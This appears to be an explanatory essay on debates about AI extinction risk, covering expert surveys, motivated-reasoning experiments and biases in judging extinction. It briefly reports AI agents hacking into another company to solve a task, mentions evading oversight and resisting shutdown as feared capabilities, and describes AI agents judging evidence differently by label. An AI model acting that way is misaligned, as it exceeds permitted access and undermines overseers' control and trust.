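# Rationalised inaction and status explanations in debates about AI risk

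## Whether a belief is true and why someone holds it

Some AI researchers, and the heads of several of the largest AI companies, think advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Others in the field think this very unlikely. Much of the dispute is about technical questions concerning machines that nobody has built yet, but a good deal of it is about the people taking part. Each side suspects the other of believing what suits it, and many people who accept the warning carry on as before.

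In an invented exchange that resembles many real ones, the head of an AI laboratory tells an interviewer that AI may kill everyone. One listener dismisses the statement as marketing, and a second says the first is in denial.

One listener suggests that a laboratory head might warn of extinction because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors like power. Another suggests why someone might not want to listen to the warning. These suggestions concern people's motives, and both could be correct without changing the chance of extinction, which depends on how future systems behave and how people handle them. Similarly, a smoke-alarm salesman who earns commission has a reason to tell a householder that the wiring is bad, and it may be bad. The householder needs an electrician to find out, because the commission doesn't show whether the salesman is right.

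People also don't always say what they believe. The charge of "marketing" concerns what the laboratory head says, and he might privately think the danger negligible, whereas the charge of "denial" concerns what the listener believes. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. An opinion column, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, describes such leaders as baffled that the public took them at their word. Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, anticipated the marketing charge when he resigned in September 2026. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, in a post that International Business Times quotes in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He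 added that executives pick sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, executives are more worried than they say in public, whereas the first listener supposed they were less worried.

### The danger in dispute

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. The usual argument starts from the possibility that an AI system will do dangerous or illegal things in pursuit of a goal that looked harmless when people set it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. People who worry about AI risk expect similar behaviour from systems that are far more capable than humans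 and that nobody could stop.

The risk counts as speculative partly because no existing AI system could cause it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would first have to get much better at skills such as long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems of the day were incapable of causing a loss of human control. There are also no past extinctions by AI from which to estimate the risk, so the case for the danger rests on arguments about how future systems will probably behave and on partial evidence from present ones.

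Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks this disqualifies the claim. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, or else they take on the nature of religious arguments. She has a point about the broadest version of the prediction, which is consistent with any observation short of the end itself. But some parts of it are easier to test, such as whether a model hides what it is doing. And if a danger would leave no survivors, nobody could confirm it in time to use the result, so the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with a new drug. Calling the risk speculative describes the kind of evidence available and leaves open how large the risk is.

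Motives get so much attention in debates about AI risk partly because outsiders mostly have to decide whom to believe, which easily leads them to ask what the speakers stand to gain. A patient who doubts a drug, by contrast, can ask to see the trial.

Many of the warnings come from a loose network of researchers, writers, funders and campaigners who organise their work around AI risk, known in the field as the AI safety community. Its members work across the industry and include Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems conform to human values, and Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who told Scripps News that the death of everyone on the planet is the most likely outcome. Members disagree a good deal. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates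 the people around MIRI and the campaigners of Pause AI from a third cluster close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Journalists tend to call all of them "doomers", as does Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which adds that their outlook is far from universal among people who work on AI.

### How far informed opinion spreads

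Well-known individuals' estimates cover nearly the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Irving puts the chance that we all die at about 50%.

Such numbers are less comparable than they look because they refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's figure, above 10%, is for human extinction within the next decade. Amodei's range of 10–25%, cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could happen with most people still alive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a still lower threshold for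 "catastrophic", harm on the order of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. People also mean different things by the same percentage. As Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out, 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it the way they would hear 10% from Boeing's head of safety just before takeoff. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton expressed both readings in one interview, saying that nobody knows how to estimate the chance and that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable.

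Surveys at least put the same question to many people. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which in 2023 collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). It is therefore accurate to report either 5% or 16% as the researchers' answer, but neither figure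 describes a view that the field shares. In the survey's own write-up, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports a median of 10% on the same question, double the earlier figure, and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The disagreement did not shrink. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, which Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. That is too strong, since half the respondents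 fall between 1% and 25%, but there is still no consensus for an outsider to defer to.

These answers are also old for this field, since fieldwork ended more than 18 months before publication. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few staff from the leading companies because those companies now publish less. A more recent poll is small and its question is vaguer. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. As Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all.

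*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. An open-ended question asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at about 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The 3% and AI Impacts' 10% measure different things, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about faked videos, which already exist. The 3% is, however, evidence against the impression that AI researchers as a group are preoccupied with extinction.

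### Explaining a belief by a motive

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have made two sorts of complaint, one about the method and one that draws attention to the people running the surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a single probability treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how unsure they are. That objection would hold or fail whoever had run the survey. But they also remark that the organisation behind it has a focus on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about researchers who fear that the results lean towards alarm, reports that the organisation received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate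 the method.

A motive explanation explains why someone holds or states a belief by citing their interests, emotions or status rather than their evidence. Examples are "she only recommends that restaurant because her brother owns it", "that is marketing" and "that is denial". It is easy to turn a claim about effects into a motive explanation without noticing. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an older Nature editorial, argues that doomsday talk benefits technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulating the industry. That is a claim about effects. It becomes a motive explanation only when somebody adds that firms talk this way *in order to* get those effects, and the addition needs its own evidence, because firms can benefit from such talk without that being their reason for it.

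A motive explanation can refer to several different things. One is motivated reasoning, which means searching for or weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. A man who hopes to keep his old car listens closely when the mechanic praises the engine and stops paying attention when the mechanic discusses the brakes. He hasn't lied to anyone, and he may sincerely believe that the car is safe. Psychologists have looked for this tendency in experiments, though it is harder to identify than the example suggests.

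Rationalisation is producing arguments for a belief or choice already settled on other grounds. For example, someone buys a sports car because it is beautiful, then tells friends how well it holds its value. That argument may be good, but it is a rationalisation because it played no part in the decision, and refuting it would not make the buyer return the car.

Other people's opinions can affect what a person believes through status, the respect and deference that person receives from a particular audience. In debates about AI risk, the same remark about extinction can raise a researcher's status with one audience and lower it with another.

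A signal is an act that informs others about a hidden quality because it is easier or more rewarding for those who have the quality. A ten-year guarantee on a washing machine is an example. A firm whose machines last can offer one cheaply, while a firm whose machines break would go bankrupt honouring it, so buyers can learn something about a machine from the offer before using it. Stated beliefs can sometimes be signals too, and some writers hold that signalling is a large part of the purpose of opinions about AI risk.

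Beliefs and statements can have causes that involve no motive. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. The models probably agree because they learned from text that includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts, forecasters or the like. This would explain the answers without any motive, and it would also mean that they are not 241 independent opinions. That makes them weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that 10% is wrong.

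### Two puzzles

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which reports these figures, asks how the belief affects the people who hold it, given that they set it aside and go to work. Experts show a milder version of the pattern. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes, yet 63% said they would be most optimistic if AI development over the next five years continued at its current pace or went faster. If both questions drew on similar respondents, at least 14% of them gave both answers.

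They may not be fooling themselves. A person can believe a danger is real and also think that slowing down would make it worse, or that the remedy is more safety research, which 72% of the same researchers wanted. An ordinary chatbot user may reason, correctly, that giving up the chatbot would change nothing. But someone who found acting inconvenient, or whose salary depended on not acting, would use the same arguments. So the first puzzle is how people who believe in a danger talk themselves out of acting on it, and how anyone, including the people themselves, could tell this apart from a sound decision to do nothing.

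The second puzzle is what follows about extinction if the first listener in the invented exchange is right, and the laboratory head really does warn about it because the warning impresses investors. To conclude that the danger is unreal would be to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from how it came to be held. Yet the motive still seems relevant, because most people have little to go on except what such speakers tell them. People on every side also have motives that could be held against them. Some suspect that the AI Impacts surveys lean towards alarm, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a possible bias in the other direction, since surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Anyone who counts a motive against a belief has to say how much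 it should count, and whether the opposite belief would survive the same test.

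## Motivated reasoning and how it can be shown

It is usually easy to think of a motive someone could have for a belief, but much harder to show that the motive influenced the belief. Psychologists have argued about how to show this since at least the 1970s, when critics pointed out that every experiment in which people seemed to believe what they wanted had another explanation, because the flattering conclusion was often also the one that fitted what people already thought. A student with years of good marks who blames a bad result on a bad exam may be protecting her pride, but a bad exam is also a plausible explanation given her record.

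In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) replied to these critics by describing how a wish could influence someone's reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer.

Accuracy goals often reduce bias. People who expect to defend their judgments to others think harder, and in several experiments they relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But trying harder doesn't help people who don't know a better method, and it can make their judgments worse. In one experiment, irrelevant details swayed people more when they expected to justify their predictions about a person.

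On Kunda's account, someone with a directional goal searches memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion she wants. If she hopes to do well at university, she recalls her past successes more readily than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that the search was one-sided, or that she could have built the opposite case from other things she knows. But she has to find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so she can believe what she wants "only to the extent that reason permits". She gives up the conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough.

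If Kunda is right, wishes should influence beliefs most where the evidence is thin or mixed, because it is then easy to build a presentable case. This is true of AI risk, where people can find respectable arguments whether they want to believe that advanced AI will be safe or that it will be a catastrophe.

Accusing someone of being "in denial" goes further than accusing them of motivated reasoning. In *The Truth About Denial*, Bardon (2020) uses "denial" for an emotionally motivated rejection of a claim despite strong evidence for it, and "wishful thinking" for a comforting belief where the evidence doesn't settle the matter. By these definitions, showing that someone is in denial about AI risk requires showing that the evidence for the risk is strong, which is usually what the accuser and the accused disagree about.

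Kunda's own best evidence came from her 1987 experiment on caffeine. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article didn't describe as at risk, consumption made no difference. Kunda included the men to check the critics' explanation, since heavy coffee drinkers of both sexes presumably start with similar opinions about coffee. The check isn't perfect, because a woman who has drunk six cups a day for years without harm has a little evidence about women and caffeine that a man lacks. But that evidence would give her the same reason to doubt a mild risk, and the heavy consumers were more sceptical only when the article described the risk as serious.

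### Skill and the reading of numbers

If people can believe only what they can build a case for, then those who are good at building cases might be able to believe more of what they want. Kunda describes an experiment in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was a green cab. Most people asked to estimate the chance that the witness is right ignore how rare green cabs are in the city. People asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer noticed this and took it into account. Having a side to argue led them to reason better than the others, though Kunda points out that they may simply have thought harder about everything.

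Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether skill with numbers makes people more or less partisan. They gave people a small table of results and asked what it showed. Comparing the raw counts gave a tempting but wrong answer, and people had to compare proportions to get the right one. When the table was about a treatment for skin rashes, people who were good with numbers did much better. When the same numbers were about a gun-control law, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic when they dislike the tempting answer and otherwise accepting it.

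This finding became well known, but it has not replicated well. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment about immigration policy with 746 people in Western Europe. Political outlook again affected how people read the numbers, but numerate people were no more polarised than anyone else. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers fixed their analysis in advance, also failed to reproduce the extra bias among numerate people. Ballarini and Sloman reported another failed replication, though Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication.

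The evidence that people's politics affect how they read data is stronger than the evidence that skill makes this worse. People on both sides of the AI debate sometimes say that their smartest opponents are the most likely to have fooled themselves. That may be true of particular people, but the experiments give it little support as a general rule.

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave German adults the same kind of task, with AI as the contested subject. One table showed how many applicants for a parking permit were satisfied with the process. Human clerks had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, and a fully automated AI system had 202 and 41. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the figures swapped, so that the clerks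 had the higher rate. A comparison group saw the same figures with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Hemesath and Tepe had already measured every participant's general attitude to AI with a questionnaire.

The parking study had 1,692 participants, and a second study, about the safety of self-driving cars and the prediction of reoffending by prisoners, had 2,464. Attitudes to AI made no difference to how often people got the answer right in the comparison groups, but made a large difference when the labels mentioned AI. In the parking study, people whose attitude strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than the comparison group, and people whose attitude went strongly against it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For reoffending, an unwelcome answer lowered accuracy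 but a welcome one didn't raise it. People's views on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had much less effect, except for reoffending, where they lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

These are big effects for a question with a correct answer, but only 52% of answers in the parking study were correct, about what guessing would produce. Many participants probably couldn't work out the table, and somebody who has to guess whether clerks or an AI did better will naturally go by what they think of AI. They can do that without wanting either result to be true. The figures also pool admirers of AI who saw a human win with sceptics who saw an AI win, so they don't show which group misread the tables more.

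### Finding fault with unwelcome research

Outside experiments, people rarely misread a table and more often dismiss the study behind it. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Both groups found more faults in the methods of the study they disagreed with, and both held their original opinion more strongly afterwards. In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, readers who had reason to dislike a finding about caffeine rated the study's methods lower than other readers did. They still recognised which parts of the study were strong, as Kunda's account would predict.

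In *Morally offensive scientific findings activate cognitive chicanery*, Clark, Kerry and colleagues (2025) examined which faults people find in research. Across five experiments, they showed 7,040 American adults research summaries that were identical except for the conclusion. For example, some people read that liberals were more open-minded than conservatives, and others read the reverse. They then asked about the quality of the research and how offensive the result was.

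Readers who disliked the conclusion were more likely to say that the writing was unclear, that data couldn't answer the question, or that the question was too complex for research. In the later experiments, readers rated ready-made comments, some of which Clark and colleagues had adapted from Schopenhauer's list of tricks for winning arguments and from a sabotage manual that the CIA declassified in 2008. Offended readers agreed more that the researchers were bigots and that a committee should check the findings before publication. They also agreed more with complaints that contradict each other, such as that the finding was preposterous and that it was old news, or that the researchers were stupid and that they were using their high intelligence to manipulate people.

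Each reader saw only one complaint from each contradictory pair about a given finding. The experiment therefore shows that offended readers would agree with whichever complaint they were shown, but not that any one person called the same researchers both stupid and cunning. This still suggests motivated reasoning, though less strongly than if individual readers had contradicted themselves.

The first two experiments gave weak and mixed support for the idea that offence makes writing seem unclear, and in the second, swapping the words had almost no effect on perceived clarity. The evidence was stronger in the three larger experiments that followed, especially for a summary that described either liberals or conservatives as more intolerant. In the last experiment, swapping the two groups in that summary moved answers on seven-point scales by an average of about 1.1 points among conservatives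 and about half a point among liberals.

### The same pattern without a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to the two designs that researchers in this field use most. In one, people see the same methods with either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as in the experiments by Clark and colleagues. In the other, people see the same information with an endorsement from either their own political side or the other side. Researchers intend to change only what people want to believe, but changing the conclusion also changes how plausible readers find it, and changing the endorser also changes how much readers trust the endorsement. The researchers therefore can't tell which change had the effect. Druckman and McGrath made a similar argument in 2019 about research on opinions on climate change.

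A numerical example illustrates the objection. Suppose a source is either fully reliable and always reports the truth, or worthless and reports "danger" or "no danger" based on a coin toss. Readers think the two possibilities are equally likely and know nothing else about the source. The source then reports danger.

Suppose a reader thought the chance of danger was 1% and that the source was equally likely to be reliable or to be tossing a coin. In 10,000 such situations, she would expect the source to be reliable in 5,000 and to report danger in 1% of those, or 50 times. In the other 5,000, she would expect the coin to produce 2,500 reports of danger. Only 50 of the 2,550 reports would come from a reliable source, so a report of danger should lower her trust in the source from 50% to about 2%. A reader who thought the chance of danger was 50% would expect 2,500 reports of danger from the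 reliable source and 2,500 from the coin, so his trust should stay at 50%.

In general, if a reader initially assigns probability *p* to danger, their trust in the source after it reports danger should be *p* / (*p* + ½). The other figures below are calculated the same way.

| Reader's initial estimate of the danger | Trust in the source after it reports danger | Trust in the source after it reports no danger | Estimate of the danger after a report of danger |
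|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 66% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 66% | 2% | 99.7% |

Neither the first reader nor the last wants any particular conclusion to be true, and both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they look biased. Each thinks well of the source when it agrees with them and dismisses it when it doesn't, although its methods are the same in both cases. If an experimenter gave half of the sceptics one report and half the other, the results would look like those of a standard experiment on motivated reasoning.

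They have also both learned from the report. It is three times as probable if there is danger as if there isn't, so all three readers should multiply their odds of danger by this likelihood ratio of three. The sceptic's odds should go from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 2.9%. A sceptic who ignored the report, or came to think the danger less likely, would be making a mistake. Anyone could catch it here because the source's reliability is given in numbers. Nobody knows the right likelihood ratio for a real article about AI risk, so an observer can't easily tell whether a reader is giving the article too little weight or the weight it deserves.

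The example shows only that the sceptic's low opinion of the source, after hearing a claim she thought very unlikely, is no evidence of a motive. It doesn't show that her original 1% was sensible. She may have reached it by wishful thinking, just as the reader at 99% may have reached that figure through fear or because friends believed it.

Clark and colleagues accept that nobody can fully separate people's evaluations from their prior beliefs. They reply that they asked about things the conclusion shouldn't affect, and that it is hard to see why a paragraph would become less clear when "liberals" and "conservatives" change places. That is a good reply for the questions about clarity, where their early results were weakest. It works less well for the comment that the research is preposterous, since a reader who finds a conclusion incredible can honestly agree. Hemesath and Tepe also accept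 that their participants may have treated the table as one more signal from a source they could doubt. Their neutral labels don't solve the problem, because adding the word "AI" brings in people's expectations about AI as well as their feelings about it.

### What a study has to vary

To isolate a motive, a study has to change what people want to believe, or when they start wanting to believe it, without changing what they know or what they expected beforehand. Several researchers have done this.

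One method is to choose a message that everyone should find equally plausible. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Thaler (2024). Participants first gave a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message, possibly false, claiming either that the answer was above their figure or that it was below. Because participants had judged the two possibilities equally likely, someone without a motive would trust either message equally. Participants trusted the message more when it moved them towards what they wanted to believe. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, although messages in ordinary life rarely take such a tidy form.

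To test for motivated reasoning with ordinary political information, Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received it. Someone who reasons correctly from two pieces of information should reach the same conclusion whichever comes first. But if the first piece gives her a reason to want a certain answer, it may affect how she takes in the second. In their first study, people read arguments about real American ballot proposals and learned, either before or after, which party's politicians supported the proposals. These endorsements strongly affected how people said they would vote. But their effect was no larger when they came first, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the arguments.

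In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading the information and others only afterwards. People arguing for the proposal were more likely than those arguing against it to say they would vote for it, by about 7% if they learned their side afterwards and nearly 12% if they knew it from the start. Both groups had the same information and the same task, so the extra gap probably comes from reading the information with a side to defend. It isn't clear how this changed their views, because a test of whether people better remembered the facts that helped their side gave no clear result.

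Little and Nunnari suggest, more tentatively, that motivated reasoning may be most common among people who spend their time arguing about politics, such as activists and politicians. If the same is true of AI risk, there is more reason to suspect it in campaigners and company spokespeople, whichever side they take, than in people who only read their arguments.

Kahan agrees that researchers have to separate motives from prior beliefs, and *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* sets out an experimental design for doing so. His group defends the theory on the Cultural Cognition Project site by arguing that the two explanations predict different things about new issues. If people have no beliefs about an issue yet, prior beliefs can't explain why they divide along party lines over it, whereas loyalty to a group can. The test is fair in principle, but few issues are so new that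 nobody has a relevant expectation. A person hearing about AI risk for the first time will already have views on technology companies and on experts who predict disaster.

Another approach is to have some people judge a study without knowing what it found. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants, that compared such blind judgments of politically relevant science with the judgments of people who knew the result. A gap between the two shows that the result affected the judgment. The gap alone doesn't show why, because the sceptic in the example above would also lower her trust in her source from 50% to 2% after it reported danger.

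For this reason Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, argues that conclusions alone are often not enough and that researchers should examine the steps leading up to them. Yang gave AI agents invented data to analyse, which left records far more complete than any record of human thought. In one task, the same health data was presented as describing the effects of alcohol, Covid vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X". The agents concluded that the exposure caused cancer most often when it was alcohol and least often when it was vaccination. This matched what they had rated as likely beforehand, so it could be ordinary reasoning from prior beliefs. More suspiciously, some agents ran more analyses and judged the same evidence differently depending on the label, especially in the medical task. The extra analyses may be legitimate, since a careful analyst also double-checks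 a surprising result, but it is much harder to defend accepting a statistical method when it gives the expected answer and rejecting it when it doesn't.

A study of motivated reasoning about AI risk could use Little and Nunnari's design and randomly assign people to argue that the danger is large or small before they all read the same material. Researchers cannot randomly assign careers, however, so if employees of AI companies give lower estimates of the danger than campaigners do, their salaries may have influenced them, or people who already thought the danger was small may have been more willing to take those jobs.

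## Errors about extinction risk that need no motive

People may also arrive at a low estimate of the danger without being influenced by their salary or wishes. The rough methods they use to judge everyday risks usually work, but some work badly for an event that has never happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, collected errors of this kind in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Almost all of his evidence came from experiments on other subjects, because psychologists had hardly begun to study how people think about extinction.

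People sometimes judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Newspapers were probably part of the reason, since a later study found that people's errors closely followed what two newspapers chose to report. Similarly, people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods. People then take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood does so much damage that the yearly average goes up.

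Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody remembers it happening. He infers this from how people judge the risk of floods and accidents. The inference is less secure for AI than for most dangers, because films have given nearly everyone vivid examples of machines turning on people, which could push estimates up.

People are also surprisingly insensitive to the number of victims. A 1993 study asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and base their offer on how the picture makes them feel. Limited household budgets could explain why the offers didn't rise a hundredfold, but not why they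 hardly rose at all. In another study, which concerned human lives, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water raised people's offers only fourfold. If people think about extinction in the same way, the difference between a disaster that kills millions and one that kills everybody may affect them very little.

Psychological distance is the sense that an event is far away in time or will happen to other people. Researchers have used it to explain why people do little about climate change, and it could also apply to AI risk, at least among those who expect the danger late in the century.

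Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would never hurt a child could hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. People who would be horrified by the destruction of Paris calmly discussed the end of everyone. He thought that the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of myths and films, so that they respond as they would to a story. He called this observation anecdotal, but later surveys offer it a little support. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good or bad. Between 66% and 70% said bad, but 21% to 27% said neither. Fewer people would probably be neutral about the destruction of Paris, though the researchers didn't ask about that. Some people may also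 have thought carefully before answering "neither", for example about the harm that humans do to animals.

### How much worse extinction is than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out what people think is bad about extinction. Slightly adapted, it asks them to compare three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of people
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

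Most people think a catastrophe that kills 80% of the population is worse than no catastrophe, and that extinction is worse still. If they count only deaths, the first difference is larger, because extinction adds only the remaining 20%. But the second is larger if they consider the future, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population but not from extinction.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked this question in research with 2,507 participants, drawn from the public in Britain and the United States and from students at Oxford. They randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the second step was bigger.

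| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| If humanity survives, it has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

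The zebra version suggests that people focus on the victims when the victims are human. The sterility version also suggests this, although its effect among Americans was too small to rule out chance.

The majority in the plain version may not have made a mistake. Someone can consistently hold that extinction is bad because of what it does to the people alive at the time, and on that view the first step is bigger. The best evidence that some people hadn't thought about the future is that the reminder told them little they didn't know, yet in both countries it doubled the share who thought the second step was bigger. But the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. And at least half of those who read it still thought the first step was bigger, which looks more like a difference in values than an oversight. The version with the better future is different because it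 changed the facts of the case.

Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 86% thought the second step was bigger. That view may have led them to choose the cause, or they may have picked it up from others who work on it. None of the versions mentioned AI.

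Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely human extinction was this century, from any cause, and how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%, compared with 15% and 40% in China. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below law and order and above transport. The public's answers about likelihood can't fully explain this low ranking, because a person can want to prevent everyone's death without caring about distant generations.

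Coleman and colleagues tried to correct the errors that might explain this. They first asked some people how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, so that the larger stakes of extinction would stand out. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, yet these people gave it no more priority over health care or education than others did. In another experiment, people took a short course on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The course didn't change their thresholds or priorities, and their estimates of the chance of extinction were lower than those of people who hadn't taken it (5% against 12%). So people don't seem to derive their priorities from these numbers, and correcting their sense of scale may change little. They may doubt that spending more would help much, or think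 that people in need today come first.

### Dividing money between several dangers

Humanity has to survive every danger it faces, so if the dangers are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose it faces two dangers, with a 0.5 chance of surviving the first and a 0.9 chance of surviving the second. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If there is enough money to add ten percentage points to one of these chances, spending it on the first danger raises the overall chance to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Spending it on the second raises the overall chance only to 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50, even though it eliminates that danger completely.

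Adding *d* to a survival chance of *s* multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + *d*/*s*, so the same improvement does more good where *s* is low. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because 0.09 × 0.40 is 0.036 and 0.04 × 0.80 is 0.032.

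Some dangers are also cheaper to reduce than others. Elga and colleagues proved that the best plan depends on the chance of surviving each danger divided by how much extra spending would raise that chance. The money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the money should be split between the two dangers so that their ratios stay equal.

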